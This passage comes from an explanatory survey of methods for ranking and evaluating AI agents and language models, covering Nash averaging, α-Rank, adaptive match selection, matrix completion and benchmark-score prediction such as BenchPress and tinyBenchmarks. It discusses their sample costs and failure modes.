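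Their alternative, Nash averaging, uses a game in which two players each choose a policy from the pool to play for them. In a Nash equilibrium, each player chooses at random, and neither could do better by changing only their own probabilities. If there are several equilibria, Nash averaging takes the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly. A policy's score is its expected payoff against that mix of policies. In rock-paper-scissors with two copies of rock, the mix is one third paper, one third scissors and one sixth for each copy of rock. All four policies score zero, as they would without the duplicate.

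Nash averaging also works on an ordinary score matrix, where one player picks the policy and the other picks the scenario. Ignoring duplicates is not always an advantage in this setting. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the method provides no way to give important tasks more weight and may judge agents on only a few tasks. The method is also limited to two players with opposed interests. Later ratings based on equilibria allow more players, but *Deviation Ratings* (2025), which proposes a general method that ignores duplicates, notes that one of these earlier ratings isn't guaranteed to do so.

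Another method, α-Rank, handles any number of players. It models a population in which everyone uses the same policy. At each step, somebody tries another policy at random, and the population switches to it if it beats the current one. The population also has a tiny chance of switching to a policy that loses, so that it never gets stuck. A policy's score is the share of time the population spends on it in the long run. Rock, paper and scissors each score one third. In games with several separate players, the population moves between line-ups of one policy per player, and one player at a time switches policy if the new one would earn that player more.

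Rashid and colleagues use an example with two good and two bad policies. Both good ones always beat both bad ones, and the second good policy beats the first 55% of the time. The population ends up on the second good policy, which scores 1, and the other three score 0. If it beat the first only 49% of the time, the two good policies would swap scores, because α-Rank, in the form most of this work uses, depends only on which policy does better in each comparison, not by how much. The airline can't learn from the scores how often a policy will succeed, and a rare disaster affects them only if it reverses a comparison.

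### How many games a reliable ranking takes

Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, worked out how many games an evaluator needs to get all these comparisons right. Suppose the payoffs that α-Rank compares always differ by at least Δ. If every estimated payoff is within Δ/2 of the truth, each comparison comes out the right way round. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of games per line-up, for |S| line-ups, K players, payoffs between −M and M, and a probability of error of at most δ:

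N > 8M²/Δ² × ln(2|S|K/δ)

With two players, ten policies each, payoffs within ±1, gaps of at least 0.1 and 95% confidence, each pairing needs 800 × ln(8,000), or about 7,190, games. The 100 pairings need 719,000 games in total, which would take 55 years on one machine at 40 minutes per game and cost $2.3 million at the HAL price. Halving the smallest gap quadruples the number of games.

Estimating a policy's average win rate takes far fewer games than α-Rank. If wins count +1 and losses −1, a payoff gap of 0.1 is a difference of five percentage points in win rate. To estimate the average win rates of the ten policies on one side to within five points, with 95% confidence for all ten at once, the evaluator can draw opponents at random and play about 1,200 games per policy, or 12,000 in total. Rankings were easier to estimate on the agent benchmarks in the first section, but α-Rank requires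 determining which payoff is larger in each of 900 comparisons, including the close ones.

In a softer version of α-Rank, larger payoff differences make a switch more likely. Rowland and colleagues prove a bound for this version, but it is useless in practice because one of its factors exceeds 10^400 with 100 line-ups. In their simulations, about 1,000 games per line-up gave reasonably accurate scores.

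### Choosing the next match

Most comparisons don't need 7,190 games. If one policy beats an opponent 95% of the time and another beats it 20% of the time, a few dozen games will show which does better. But the evaluator doesn't know the gaps in advance, so Rowland and colleagues designed an algorithm, ResponseGraphUCB, that finds them along the way:

1. List every pair of line-ups that α-Rank has to compare.
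2. Pick a line-up that appears in an unresolved comparison, play one game, and update its average payoff and confidence interval.
3. When the intervals of two line-ups no longer overlap, record which is higher and cross the comparison off the list.
4. Continue until the list is empty, then compute α-Rank from the estimated table.

Rowland and colleagues prove that all the comparisons are correct with the chosen probability if the intervals are wide enough to allow for checking after every game. The guarantee requires that no two compared payoffs are equal, because no number of games could separate equal payoffs.

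Using the rules of the game can reduce the number of games needed further. When the two seats are interchangeable, A's result against B also gives B's result against A, and the evaluator already knows that a policy scores 50% against itself. In a small example with two policies, this reduced the number from 244 to 20.

Rowland and colleagues tested the algorithm on randomly generated games, on simulated soccer between ten trained agents, and on a three-player version of Kuhn poker, a very simple card game. They drew each game's winner from payoff tables they already had, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes. In soccer, the versions with full guarantees used the entire budget of 100,000 games without finishing the 900 comparisons. Accepting a higher risk of error on each comparison led to fewer errors overall there, because the main versions played one pair of line-ups until they had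 settled it. With a strict standard, they used nearly all their games on a few close pairs and had few left for the rest.

A relaxed version, which lets the intervals overlap slightly, needed about a tenth as many games and made few errors, but it has no guarantee. For an evaluator who runs out of money before the list is empty, Rowland and colleagues also give an efficient way to calculate the highest and lowest α-Rank scores that each line-up could have, given the remaining uncertainty.

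ResponseGraphUCB tries to resolve every comparison, even those that could not change the ranking. In the example with two good and two bad policies, the bad ones are exactly tied, so the algorithm would keep playing them against each other forever. Only the comparison between the two good policies matters, and a 55% to 45% result between them becomes statistically significant after about 380 games.

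Rashid and colleagues choose each match by how much it should reveal about the ranking itself. Their method keeps a probability distribution over the whole payoff table, draws many possible tables from it, and computes α-Rank for each to measure how uncertain the ranking is. For every possible match, it simulates several results, updates the distribution on each, and measures the uncertainty that would remain. It then plays the match expected to leave the least uncertainty. With four policies, choosing one match takes 16 possible matches × 10 simulated results × 500 tables = 80,000 computations of α-Rank. To reduce computation, the method plays the chosen match several times before choosing again.

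In the game with four policies, this concentrated the testing on the two good ones but gave little benefit over ResponseGraphUCB. The advantage was clear in a larger game with five bad policies and three good ones that beat each other in a cycle. It was larger when both methods knew in advance which payoffs had to be equal. These synthetic games were designed to contain many irrelevant comparisons, so they show the method at its best. But real pools often contain clearly weak policies, such as early versions from training, and 80,000 quick calculations take little time compared with a two-hour game.

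### Filling in matches that nobody played

Both methods involve playing most line-ups at least once. When that is impractical, the evaluator can play some of them and complete the payoff table with the low-rank methods described earlier. Rowland and colleagues tried this on the soccer data, using tables of win rates, odds and logits. Completing the logits usually gave the most accurate ranking.

Low-rank prediction from logits makes sense if strength explains most of the results. The logit of a win rate is then the difference between two ratings, so the table of logits has rank two. A cyclic pattern, as in rock-paper-scissors, adds another two to the rank. Without such a pattern, the table of odds has rank one, but odds exaggerate the differences between high win rates. A win rate of 99% becomes odds of 99 and one of 99.9% becomes odds of 999, so a few lopsided pairings can dominate the fit.

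Rowland and colleagues suggest adaptive sampling for evaluators who can play every line-up at least once, and completion for those who can't. They call their completion experiments preliminary, and these cover only two-player games with a winner and a loser.

Du, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating α-Rank from A Few Entries with Low Rank Matrix Completion*, studied completion in more detail. They prove that for n policies and a payoff table of rank r, a number of cells on the order of n × r × log n is enough for a good ranking, provided the table meets the usual recovery conditions. Whether this is a saving depends on the rank, and many real games have a high one:

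| Game | Policies | Rank of the payoff table |
|---|---|---|
| Three-move parity game | 160 | 14 |
| Blotto (dividing troops between battlefields) | 1,001 | 50 |
| Hex on a 3 × 3 board | 766 | 764 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 880 | 880 |
| AlphaStar (DeepMind's StarCraft II agents) | 888 | 888 |

A full-rank table can still be close to a low-rank one if most of its patterns are weak. Du and colleagues approximated the AlphaStar table with one of rank 32. On a selection of real games, they needed 60% to 80% fewer cells than the full table. The same saving on a table as large as AlphaStar's would still leave between 158,000 and 315,000 cells to measure.

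Those savings assume that each measured cell holds the exact payoff, which in practice takes many games to measure. Du and colleagues also have a theorem for noisy results, but it includes the same kind of factor that made the bound for the softer α-Rank useless. Completion is also least reliable for close pairings, where α-Rank is most sensitive to errors. If one of the two best policies beats the other 51% of the time but the completed table has 49%, that two-point error puts the wrong policy first. A sensible approach would therefore be to complete the table first and then use the remaining games on the closest pairings near the top.

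### A planner against nature

An evaluator can also treat an ordinary score matrix as a game in which an imaginary opponent chooses the scenario. *Scenario-based decision-making for power systems investment planning* (Liu and Teytaud, 2016) does this for investments in electricity supply. Each policy is an investment plan that sets ten items, such as coal, wind power and nuclear fission, to none, half or full. Each scenario sets nine uncertainties, including breakthroughs in solar power, a climate disaster and nuclear terrorism, to one of three levels. The matrix therefore has 3^10 = 59,049 plans and 3^9 = 19,683 scenarios, or 1.16 billion cells.

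Nobody knows the probabilities of these scenarios, so the planner can't take a random sample that represents the future. A common alternative, the Wald criterion, chooses the plan whose worst scenario is least bad. This generally requires reading every cell, and it treats Nature as an opponent who picks the scenario after seeing the plan. Liu and Teytaud find this hard to believe, since investing heavily in solar power doesn't make the technology turn out worse.

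They look for a Nash equilibrium instead, in which Nature chooses without knowing the plan. The planner may then gain by choosing at random. Suppose plan A earns 1 in a dry year and 0 in a wet one, and plan B does the reverse. Either plan alone could earn 0, but choosing between them by coin toss earns 0.5 on average in both kinds of year.

Liu and Teytaud find the equilibrium by letting two learning algorithms play each other. In each round, the planner's algorithm draws a plan, Nature's draws a scenario, and a simulation gives the payoff for that one cell. A high payoff makes the planner's algorithm more likely to draw that plan again, and a low payoff makes Nature's more likely to draw that scenario again. Both keep choosing some options at random to avoid missing good ones. After the last round, the method drops every plan and scenario whose probability is below a threshold, which leaves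 a short list of strong plans and a short list of dangerous scenarios.

As the number of simulations grew, the worst-case payoff of the most likely plan improved:

| Simulations | Share of cells read, at most | Payoff in the worst scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 47,240 | 0.004% | −0.94 |
| 188,960 | 0.016% | −0.46 |
| 755,840 | 0.07% | 0.18 |
| 3.0 million | 0.26% | 0.32 |
| 12.1 million | 1.04% | 0.33 |

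These are averages over 100 runs, which barely differed from one another at the largest size. In this version of the model, a single plan did at least as well in the worst case as the mixtures the method found. Liu and Teytaud then added a bonus for plans that matched what Nature did, such as investing in nuclear fusion when there was a breakthrough in fusion. With a moderate bonus, a mixture beat the single most likely plan at every number of simulations. An airline could use a mixture by assigning each conversation at random to one of several policies, though a country could hardly choose its power stations that way.

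Unlike matrix completion, this method doesn't predict the cells it skips. It skips cells for plans that look weak or scenarios that look harmless, so its results can't give an average over all scenarios. It also finds a scenario that would ruin the chosen plan only if Nature's algorithm tries that scenario against that plan.

Liu and Teytaud describe their model as simple and not meant to be realistic. They have in mind real problems where one simulation takes hours, but even at one hour each, the 755,840 simulations that first brought the worst case above zero would take 86 years on one machine. The reduction in simulations depends on having many policies as well as many scenarios, because the number needed grows roughly as (K + S) × log(K + S), for K policies and S scenarios, instead of K × S. Leaving aside constants and the precision required, that is about 890,000 instead of 1.16 billion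 for the power study, and 3.0 million instead of 9.6 million for an airline with 40 policies and 240,000 scenarios.

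## Experiments that predict whole benchmarks

The recovery theorems give no guarantee for a matrix as small as the public record of benchmark scores, so the evidence that those scores can be predicted comes from experiments that hide known scores and predict them from the rest. In the experiments below, each column is a whole benchmark and each policy is a language model, so one good prediction could replace a full benchmark run.

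Zeng and Papailiopoulos call their method BenchPress. To build its matrix, they read every release post, system card and technical report for a few recent models, then did the same for each new model those documents mentioned. They kept one setting per model and one version of each benchmark, because a method can easily predict a score from a near-duplicate column. They also required at least 15 scores per model and eight per benchmark. This left the sparse matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks that the earlier sections used as an example.

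The main test of BenchPress involved hiding half of each model's scores, fitting alternating least squares to the rest, and repeating this with different random choices. The median error was 4.6 points. Guessing each benchmark's average for every model gives an error of about 10 points, roughly twice as large.

The method also worked on scores collected by others. On a matrix from HELM, a public leaderboard that runs many models on a common set of tasks, the median error was 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 for guessing each benchmark's median. On a community collection called Every Eval Ever, the median error was also 2.9 points, compared with 7.0 for guessing the median. On an August 2026 update of the researchers' own matrix, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the method's median error was 4.4 points.

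A language model can also make such predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the known scores of the target model and five similar models, and asked it to predict the missing score. Its median error was 4.7 points with model and benchmark names removed, about the same as BenchPress's, and 3.5 points with the names visible. Some of that gain may come from general knowledge about the models, but GPT-5.5 may also have memorized the hidden scores from its training data.

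### How strong the evidence for rank two is

BenchPress describes each model with two strengths, plus the offsets for its overall level. Zeng and Papailiopoulos base this choice on two tests.

One test compares ranks by how well they predict hidden scores. With Soft-Impute, a standard matrix completion method, rank two gave the lowest error on both raw scores and the logit scale. To check whether the method was just copying scores from a model's close relatives, a second test removed the newest 17 models from the training data and predicted each from older models and two thirds of its own scores. Rank two was still best on the logit scale, but ranks one to three were about equally good on raw scores.

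The other test looks for blocks of the matrix with no gaps, where the number of patterns can be computed directly. After subtracting each benchmark's average, they measured how much of the remaining variation one or two patterns explain:

| Models in the block | Benchmarks | Explained by one pattern | Explained by two | Most patterns possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 4 | 90.4% | 97.6% | 4 |
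| 11 | 7 | 78.2% | 91.2% | 7 |
| 7 | 10 | 86.5% | 95.0% | 6 |
| 6 | 13 | 89.6% | 95.9% | 5 |

The last column follows from the size of each block and shows how weak this test is. Six models can differ from their average in at most five ways, however many benchmarks they take, so the two largest patterns must explain at least 40% of the variation even in random numbers. The block with the most benchmarks has only 78 of the matrix's 11,172 cells, and developers and leaderboards chose to test its models on the same 13 benchmarks. The high percentages show that one pattern dominates, but they cannot rule out a third or fourth pattern among the other models.

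The number of patterns needed to explain the scores varies between matrices. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) counted how many it takes to explain 90% of the variation in three sets of public scores. Two were enough for 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. It took six for 263 text-embedding models on 56 tasks, and eight for 118 models on 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards. Of the three, the pooled matrix is most like BenchPress's in size and sparsity, so two patterns are probably not enough for every set of language model scores.

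All 133 benchmarks contribute to the dominant pattern in the same direction, and it ranks the models in nearly the same order as their average scores. The second pattern separates long-context and coding benchmarks from competition maths and web search. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above the much stronger GPT-5.5 on this pattern, so it doesn't measure quality.

### Five benchmarks in place of 133

If a few patterns explain most scores, an evaluator could run a new model on a small probe set of benchmarks and predict the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the probes greedily. They tried every benchmark as the first probe, kept the one that gave the lowest error across all models, then looked for the best second probe to add, and so on. The five probes they chose were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam, the Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro and the ARC-AGI-1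 puzzles. The median error was 3.93 points with these five, and 4.55 when they chose only from a list of cheap benchmarks.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos selected the probes for their low error on the same scores they then used to calculate the 3.93, so that figure is not an estimate of how well the probes would work on a new model. An evaluator would create the same problem by picking the best of 40 policies and reporting its winning score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge this and add that anyone with a different matrix should repeat the selection.

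The figure also includes the probes' own scores, which count as predictions with zero error. The average model has 31 known scores, so up to 16% of the errors are zero by construction. If 16% are zero, the median error of 3.93 points is only the 40th percentile of the errors on actual predictions, and as many as 60% of those predictions could have missed by more.

### Predicting models before their release

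A stricter test imitates what happens when a new model comes out. Zeng and Papailiopoulos took 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025, each with more than 20 known scores. They predicted each model's scores using only models released before it and a few of its own scores, chosen at random. The median model had an error of 9.20 points when they revealed one score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

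Here too the revealed scores count as perfect predictions, and the effect is larger because these models have fewer scores to begin with:

| Model | Known scores | Error after one score | After five | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Median of the 27 models | 34 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.6 |

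Revealing ten of Grok 3 Beta's 21 scores leaves 11 to predict. The median of 21 errors is the 11th smallest, and the ten revealed scores have zero error, so the median of 0.5 is the smallest of the 11 real prediction errors (if the method predicted all of them). For a model with 34 known scores, the median after ten revealed scores is still lower than about 70% of the real prediction errors. The zeros have the least effect on the three models with the most known scores. Their errors after ten revealed scores were between 4 and 6 points, which is a more realistic expectation than 2.57.

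Even so, the test supports the central claim. A handful of real scores greatly improves the predictions, and the method needed as few as 23 older models to learn from. But the older models usually included some nearly as strong as the target. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that BenchPress is not meant for predicting a much stronger model's scores from weaker models alone, and that a method based on scaling laws suits that case better.

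### Which rankings survive

An evaluator who only wants to know which of two models is better on a benchmark can tolerate some error in both scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled in each benchmark's leaderboard with predicted scores and checked the order of every pair of models in which at least one score was predicted. When the true scores were at least five points apart, the typical benchmark had 92.1% of pairs in the right order. This fell to 88.0% for pairs at least two points apart and 83.8% for all pairs without a tie.

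Random guessing would get half of these pairs right, and many of them are easy, such as a small model from 2024 against a leading one from 2026. Choosing the best models is harder. The overlap between the predicted and true top tenth of each leaderboard was 72.4%, so a company that used the predictions to draw up a shortlist would miss more than a quarter of the models that belonged on it.

### What makes a model hard to predict

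The typical error was about 40 times larger for the hardest model to predict than for the easiest, but most models were close to the median. The median model's error was 7.6% of the true score, and 74 of the 84 models had errors below 15%. An evaluator with a new model needs to know whether its error is likely to be as large as those of the other ten.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible explanations, with a correction for testing so many. For some, they compared models or benchmarks as they were, and for others they removed data and measured how much worse the predictions became. Five factors made a model harder to predict:

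- it had few known scores
- no other model in the matrix had a closely matching profile
- the training data contained only much older models
- it was not a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering
- its scores were low

Scores on a benchmark were harder to predict if they varied widely between models, if few models had been tested on it, or if no other benchmark correlated strongly with it. Removing all the benchmarks on the same subject made no clear difference. Removing all the models from the same developer also made no clear difference, which suggests that the method relies on models having similar score profiles and not on their sharing a developer.

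They used most of these factors to build a reliability score for each prediction. A small neural network learned to forecast the size of the error from the amount of supporting data and the level of disagreement about the cell among roughly a dozen other prediction methods. The median error was 1.83 points for the 20% of predictions rated most reliable and 3.10 points for the top 60%.

They also turned the score into intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, and these were about 27 points wide. A predicted score of 70 would have a range of roughly 56 to 84. The median error of 4.6 doesn't reflect this width because half the predictions had larger errors, and the median doesn't measure how much larger. For comparison, a random sample of 200 questions from a benchmark gives a 95% interval about 14 points wide at a pass rate of 60%.

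The reliability score can also be misleading, because the other prediction methods it uses also assume that similar models or similar benchmarks get similar scores. If a model has a weakness that similar models don't share, all the methods will be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement will make the prediction seem reliable.

### Choosing which benchmarks to run

Smola studied probe sets more systematically, on 11 matrices of public scores. For each matrix, Smola repeatedly held out a tenth of the models, chose probe benchmarks using only the other models, and predicted the held-out models' remaining scores with a linear regression based on the correlations between benchmarks. Because the held-out models play no part in choosing the probes, this tests the probe set in a way the 3.93 figure doesn't.

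The rule that Smola recommends, facility location, gives each benchmark credit for its best stand-in among the probes. If r_ij is the correlation between benchmarks i and j, with negative values counted as zero, a probe set A has the value

F(A) = sum over all benchmarks j of the largest r_ij with i in A

Suppose three chemistry tests correlate at 0.9 with one another, and a general quiz correlates at 0.8 with both a history test and a law test. History and law correlate at 0.4, and each chemistry test correlates at 0.2 with the quiz, the history test and the law test. A seventh test, of typing speed, correlates with nothing. A chemistry test is the best first probe, with a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 3 × 0.2 = 3.4. The quiz is the best second probe because it adds 0.8 for itself and 0.6 each for history and law, or 2.0 in all. A second chemistry test would add only 0.1, and the typing test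 would add 1.0.

An older approach, which comes from deciding where to place sensors, picks the benchmarks whose scores carry the most information. One method chooses whichever benchmark the current probes predict worst. In the example, it chooses the typing test, which doesn't help predict any other benchmark. Another method uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing the probes' scores reduces uncertainty about the other benchmarks' scores. An earlier version of Smola's paper recommended mutual information, but the comparison behind that recommendation turned out to depend on an exact tie that rounding errors had broken.

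The table shows the share of the variation in unmeasured scores explained by predictions from five probes. A value of 1 means the predictions were perfect, and 0 means they were no better than the average of the earlier models.

| Matrix | Cells filled | Facility location | Mutual information | Random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 100% | 0.919 | 0.906 | 0.890 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 77% | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.744 |
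| Nine pooled leaderboards | 31% | 0.614 | 0.465 | 0.563 |
| Early BenchPress matrix | 34% | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.120 |

Facility location was never significantly worse than random choice on any of the 11 matrices with three, five or ten probes, and it was significantly better in 16 of 32 comparisons. Its advantage is largest for very small probe sets. On the text-embedding tasks, it beat random choice by 0.157 with one probe, but with five the difference was 0.023 and no longer significant.

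On the early BenchPress matrix of 83 models and 49 benchmarks, no selection rule was significantly better than picking benchmarks at random. One rule Smola tested, explained variance, is Zeng and Papailiopoulos's greedy method combined with Smola's predictor. The five benchmarks it picked would have explained 76% of the variation if the estimated correlations had been exact. On held-out models, however, predictions from those five were slightly worse than predicting the average (−0.085), because too few models had scores on the same benchmarks to distinguish real correlations from chance ones.

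This is a serious problem for recommending a fixed probe set, and it conflicts with Zeng and Papailiopoulos's claim that the choice of benchmarks matters far more than their number. It doesn't directly refute them, because their later matrix is larger, their predictor is different, and Smola's measure squares the errors, so large misses count heavily in it but have little effect on a median. But nobody has yet shown that BenchPress's five probes predict better than five random ones on models that weren't used to choose them.

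Smola also tested whether a choice of probes keeps working as models improve. With five probes chosen on older models, facility location did best on newer models from two leaderboards and was close to the best on a third, but each result comes from a single split between older and newer models. When limited to 1% of MMLU's questions, facility location explained 84% of the variation if it took the length of each subject's test into account, but only 37% if it ignored length.

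When Smola chose probes without considering a group of benchmarks, the probes predicted that group no better than random probes did, so general benchmarks may not reveal special abilities.

### Choosing a predictor

A better predictor might extract more information from the same probes. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, trained a neural network called MatrixFormer to fill gaps in tables of any kind. They trained it on more than a million artificial matrices with various patterns and kinds of gaps, and on no benchmark scores. It fills every gap in a new table in one pass, with no fitting.

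They compared it with Smola's regression on four of Smola's matrices. The errors below are root-mean-square errors after revealing up to 15 scores per model, where 1 is the standard deviation of scores on a benchmark:

| Matrix | MatrixFormer | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.290 | 0.271 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 0.608 | 0.717 |
| Early BenchPress matrix | 0.907 | 1.179 |

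MatrixFormer did better than the regression on the two sparse matrices, where correlations are hard to estimate, but not on the two dense ones. On the BenchPress matrix, the regression was hardly better than guessing each benchmark's average, so MatrixFormer's lower error is a real improvement, but the error is still large. Part of its lead on the pooled leaderboards came from one extreme score. Without the group of models that contained that score, the comparison was 0.602 against 0.637.

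Saha and colleagues did not compare MatrixFormer with BenchPress's own predictor. They chose the revealed benchmarks at random or by the two information rules and did not try facility location. Smola found that low-rank completion was not significantly better than the regression on the probes that facility location selected. So no experiment has yet combined the best way of choosing benchmarks with the best predictors on the same recent scores.

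All these methods use only the scores. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) also uses the models' answers, which evaluators have often stored. The method converts each question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It treats two models as similar if they give similar answers to similar questions, even if they haven't answered any of the same questions. It then predicts a model's missing score from the scores of the models most like it.

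On 45 models and 16 tasks with half of the task scores missing, low-rank completion had an average error of 9.6 points. Using the models' stored answers instead reduced this to 7.0, and combining the two methods gave 6.9. On another set of 93 models and 18 tasks, using the answers reduced the error only from 10.5 to 10.4, but with just ten models and 80% of the scores missing, it reduced the error from 20.8 to 17.1. Stored answers seem most useful when scores are scarce, but they are harder to get because most public leaderboards publish only scores.

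### Predictable does not mean unnecessary

Zeng and Papailiopoulos argue that a benchmark can still be worth running when BenchPress predicts its scores well. They write that they identify scores that are "currently inferable from others, not benchmarks whose existence is unnecessary". A real run can still show where a model fails, whether its training data may have included the test questions, and how it performs on new kinds of data.

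A model trained on the test questions, for example, will probably score higher on that benchmark than you would predict from its other results. The difference between the real and predicted scores is a warning sign, but an evaluator who accepts the prediction instead of running the benchmark will never see it. Predictions may be more useful as a baseline for spotting surprises in real runs than as a replacement for them.

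Developers are a major source of the scores that BenchPress predicts, and they may choose flattering settings. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say in one place that about four in five scores come from the model providers' own materials, and in another that about half come from outside the model's own provider. Both could be true if many scores come from tables in which one developer reports its rivals' results. As with scores that developers leave out, a test on hidden published scores would not reveal inflation from flattering settings. Honest scores also differ, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the software that runs a benchmark can move a score by more than five points, which is larger than the method's median error.

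For almost every benchmark, Zeng and Papailiopoulos could find another that correlated with it at 0.85 or more, but some of these correlations rest on only five models with scores on both benchmarks. One benchmark of professional work and one of web search correlated at 0.99 on five leading models, which they attribute to the choice of models rather than to similarity between the tasks.

I am more concerned about unusual models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos list as their first limitation that BenchPress cannot reliably predict the scores of a model whose profile has no close neighbour in the matrix. Such a model might be unexpectedly good at hacking, or excellent at coding but careless with customers' data, and finding it may be the whole purpose of the evaluation. The benchmark least correlated with any other was a safety suite, whose closest match was a coding test, at a correlation of 0.62.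 This is only one suite, but it suggests that capability scores may be a poor basis for inferring safety.

The predictions also depend on people continuing to run the benchmarks. BenchPress predicts a benchmark's scores better when many models have been tested on it and some of those models are recent. If developers stopped running the benchmarks that looked predictable, the matrix would become outdated and the predictions would get worse. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe rank two as a property of the current data that may not hold for future models.

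Predictions are still good enough for some decisions. Suppose the airline will consider only models that score at least 60 on a benchmark of tool use. If BenchPress predicts 85, with a 90% interval from 71 to 99, running the benchmark is unlikely to change the decision. If BenchPress predicts 65, the interval runs from about 51 to 79, which includes 60, so the airline should run the benchmark. The public matrix has no column for false refund claims, so the airline has to write its own scenarios and test the model on them.

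## Experiments that shorten question sets

BenchPress estimates a model's score on a benchmark the model has not been run on. More often, evaluators run a small part of the benchmark and use the results to estimate the full score. Each column of the score matrix then represents a single question, and the evaluator has to choose which questions to ask and how to calculate the estimate from the answers.

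*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cut MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100 and estimated the full scores of newly released models with an average error of 1.9 points. For a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly, an estimate from 100 random questions would be off by 3.9 points on average, and reducing that error to 1.9 points would take about 400 random questions.

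### How 100 questions stand for 14,000

The method starts with results from older models that have answered every question. Its simplest version groups questions that mostly the same models got right. It then keeps the question nearest the centre of each group and weights it by the group's share of the benchmark.

Suppose three older models have answered 1,000 questions. All three passed 500 of them, only the two stronger models passed another 300, and none passed the last 200. The evaluator asks a new model one question from each group and weights each result by the group's share of the questions (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2). If the model passes the first two and fails the third, its estimated score is 80%.

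This works if the new model makes the same kinds of mistakes as the old ones, so that its result on one question in a group predicts its results on the others. If the new model would pass half of the 200 hardest questions, its true score is 90%, but the estimate will be either 80% or 100%, depending on which hard question the method picked.

The Lean proofs in the first section show how large this error can get. Eight of the nine models failed the same 125 of the 341 tasks, so grouping tasks by those eight models' results would put all 125 in one group, and only one of them would be tested. The ninth model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 66 of the 125. This group alone would make its estimated score 17 percentage points too high if it solved the chosen task, and 19 points too low if it failed.

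Maia Polo and colleagues recommend a second version that groups questions by their parameters in item response theory (IRT). These parameters are a question's difficulty and up to 15 numbers for how much it depends on different abilities. They expected this version to be less sensitive to chance patterns in which models answered which questions correctly. On 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology or finance, the error of the simple grouping grew, while the IRT version was only slightly affected.

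The fitted IRT model also predicts the answers to the questions that the evaluator skipped. The final estimate mixes the two sources:

estimate = λ × (weighted score on the tested questions) + (1 − λ) × (score with IRT predictions filled in)

The weight on the first score is λ = b²/(b² + v), where v is the variance of the first score and b is the likely bias of the second. If the first has a standard error of 2.2 points and the second a bias of 3 points, λ is about 0.65. Maia Polo and colleagues estimate b by fitting the IRT model to some of the older models and predicting the others. If the bias for a new model is 10 points but the estimate of b is still 3, λ will be 0.65 when it should be about 0.95, and 3.5 points of bias will remain in the combined estimate.

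"tinyBenchmarks" tested a method for estimating benchmark scores from fewer questions. It used results for 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers six benchmarks with about 29,000 questions in total. One test held out a random quarter of the models, and another held out the newest quarter. In both, estimates from 100 questions per benchmark were off by about two points on average. The paper warns that errors could grow if capabilities increase rapidly, and it recommends choosing the questions again as newer models appear.

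### Tests on stronger models

Holding out the newest models only partly tests that warning, because a new model can be weaker than an old one. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) separated models by strength instead. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from roughly 80 to 450 models. They let each method test a new model on only 50 questions.

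In their first experiment, they fitted the methods to a random three quarters of the models and predicted the rest. In the second, they fitted the methods to the weaker half and predicted the strongest 30%. They repeated each experiment 100 times. The table shows the average error in points for seven of the methods:

| Method | Random models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
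|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples plus regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Matrix completion | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Grouping by correct answers | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks (IRT and grouping) | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Weighted estimator | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression in the second row learns from the older models how answers to the 50 sampled questions relate to the full score. In the first experiment, this simple method beat most others, including tinyBenchmarks. Searching through 10,000 samples for the best 50 questions reduced the error only from 2.9 to 2.7 points. For models similar to the older ones, learning from past scores matters much more than choosing the questions carefully.

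For stronger models, the regression's error was about three times that of the plain average. Quadrupling the number of questions hardly reduced this error, so most of it must be bias. The regression was fitted only to weaker models, and ridge regression, the type used, pulls predictions towards the average of the models it was fitted to. Matrix completion did even worse with 50 questions, although it had beaten the plain average in the first experiment.

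TinyBenchmarks held up much better on stronger models, but it no longer improved on a random sample. Its average error was close to the random sample's with 50 questions and half a point higher with 200. Only the weighted estimator in the last row beat the plain average across the 19 benchmarks.

The second experiment is a harder test than most new releases would pose, because it leaves out the models between the weaker half and the top 30%. A new model is usually close in strength to some existing models, as in BenchPress's tests on later models. But an evaluator can't be sure of this before testing the model, and they would want to measure a large jump in ability accurately.

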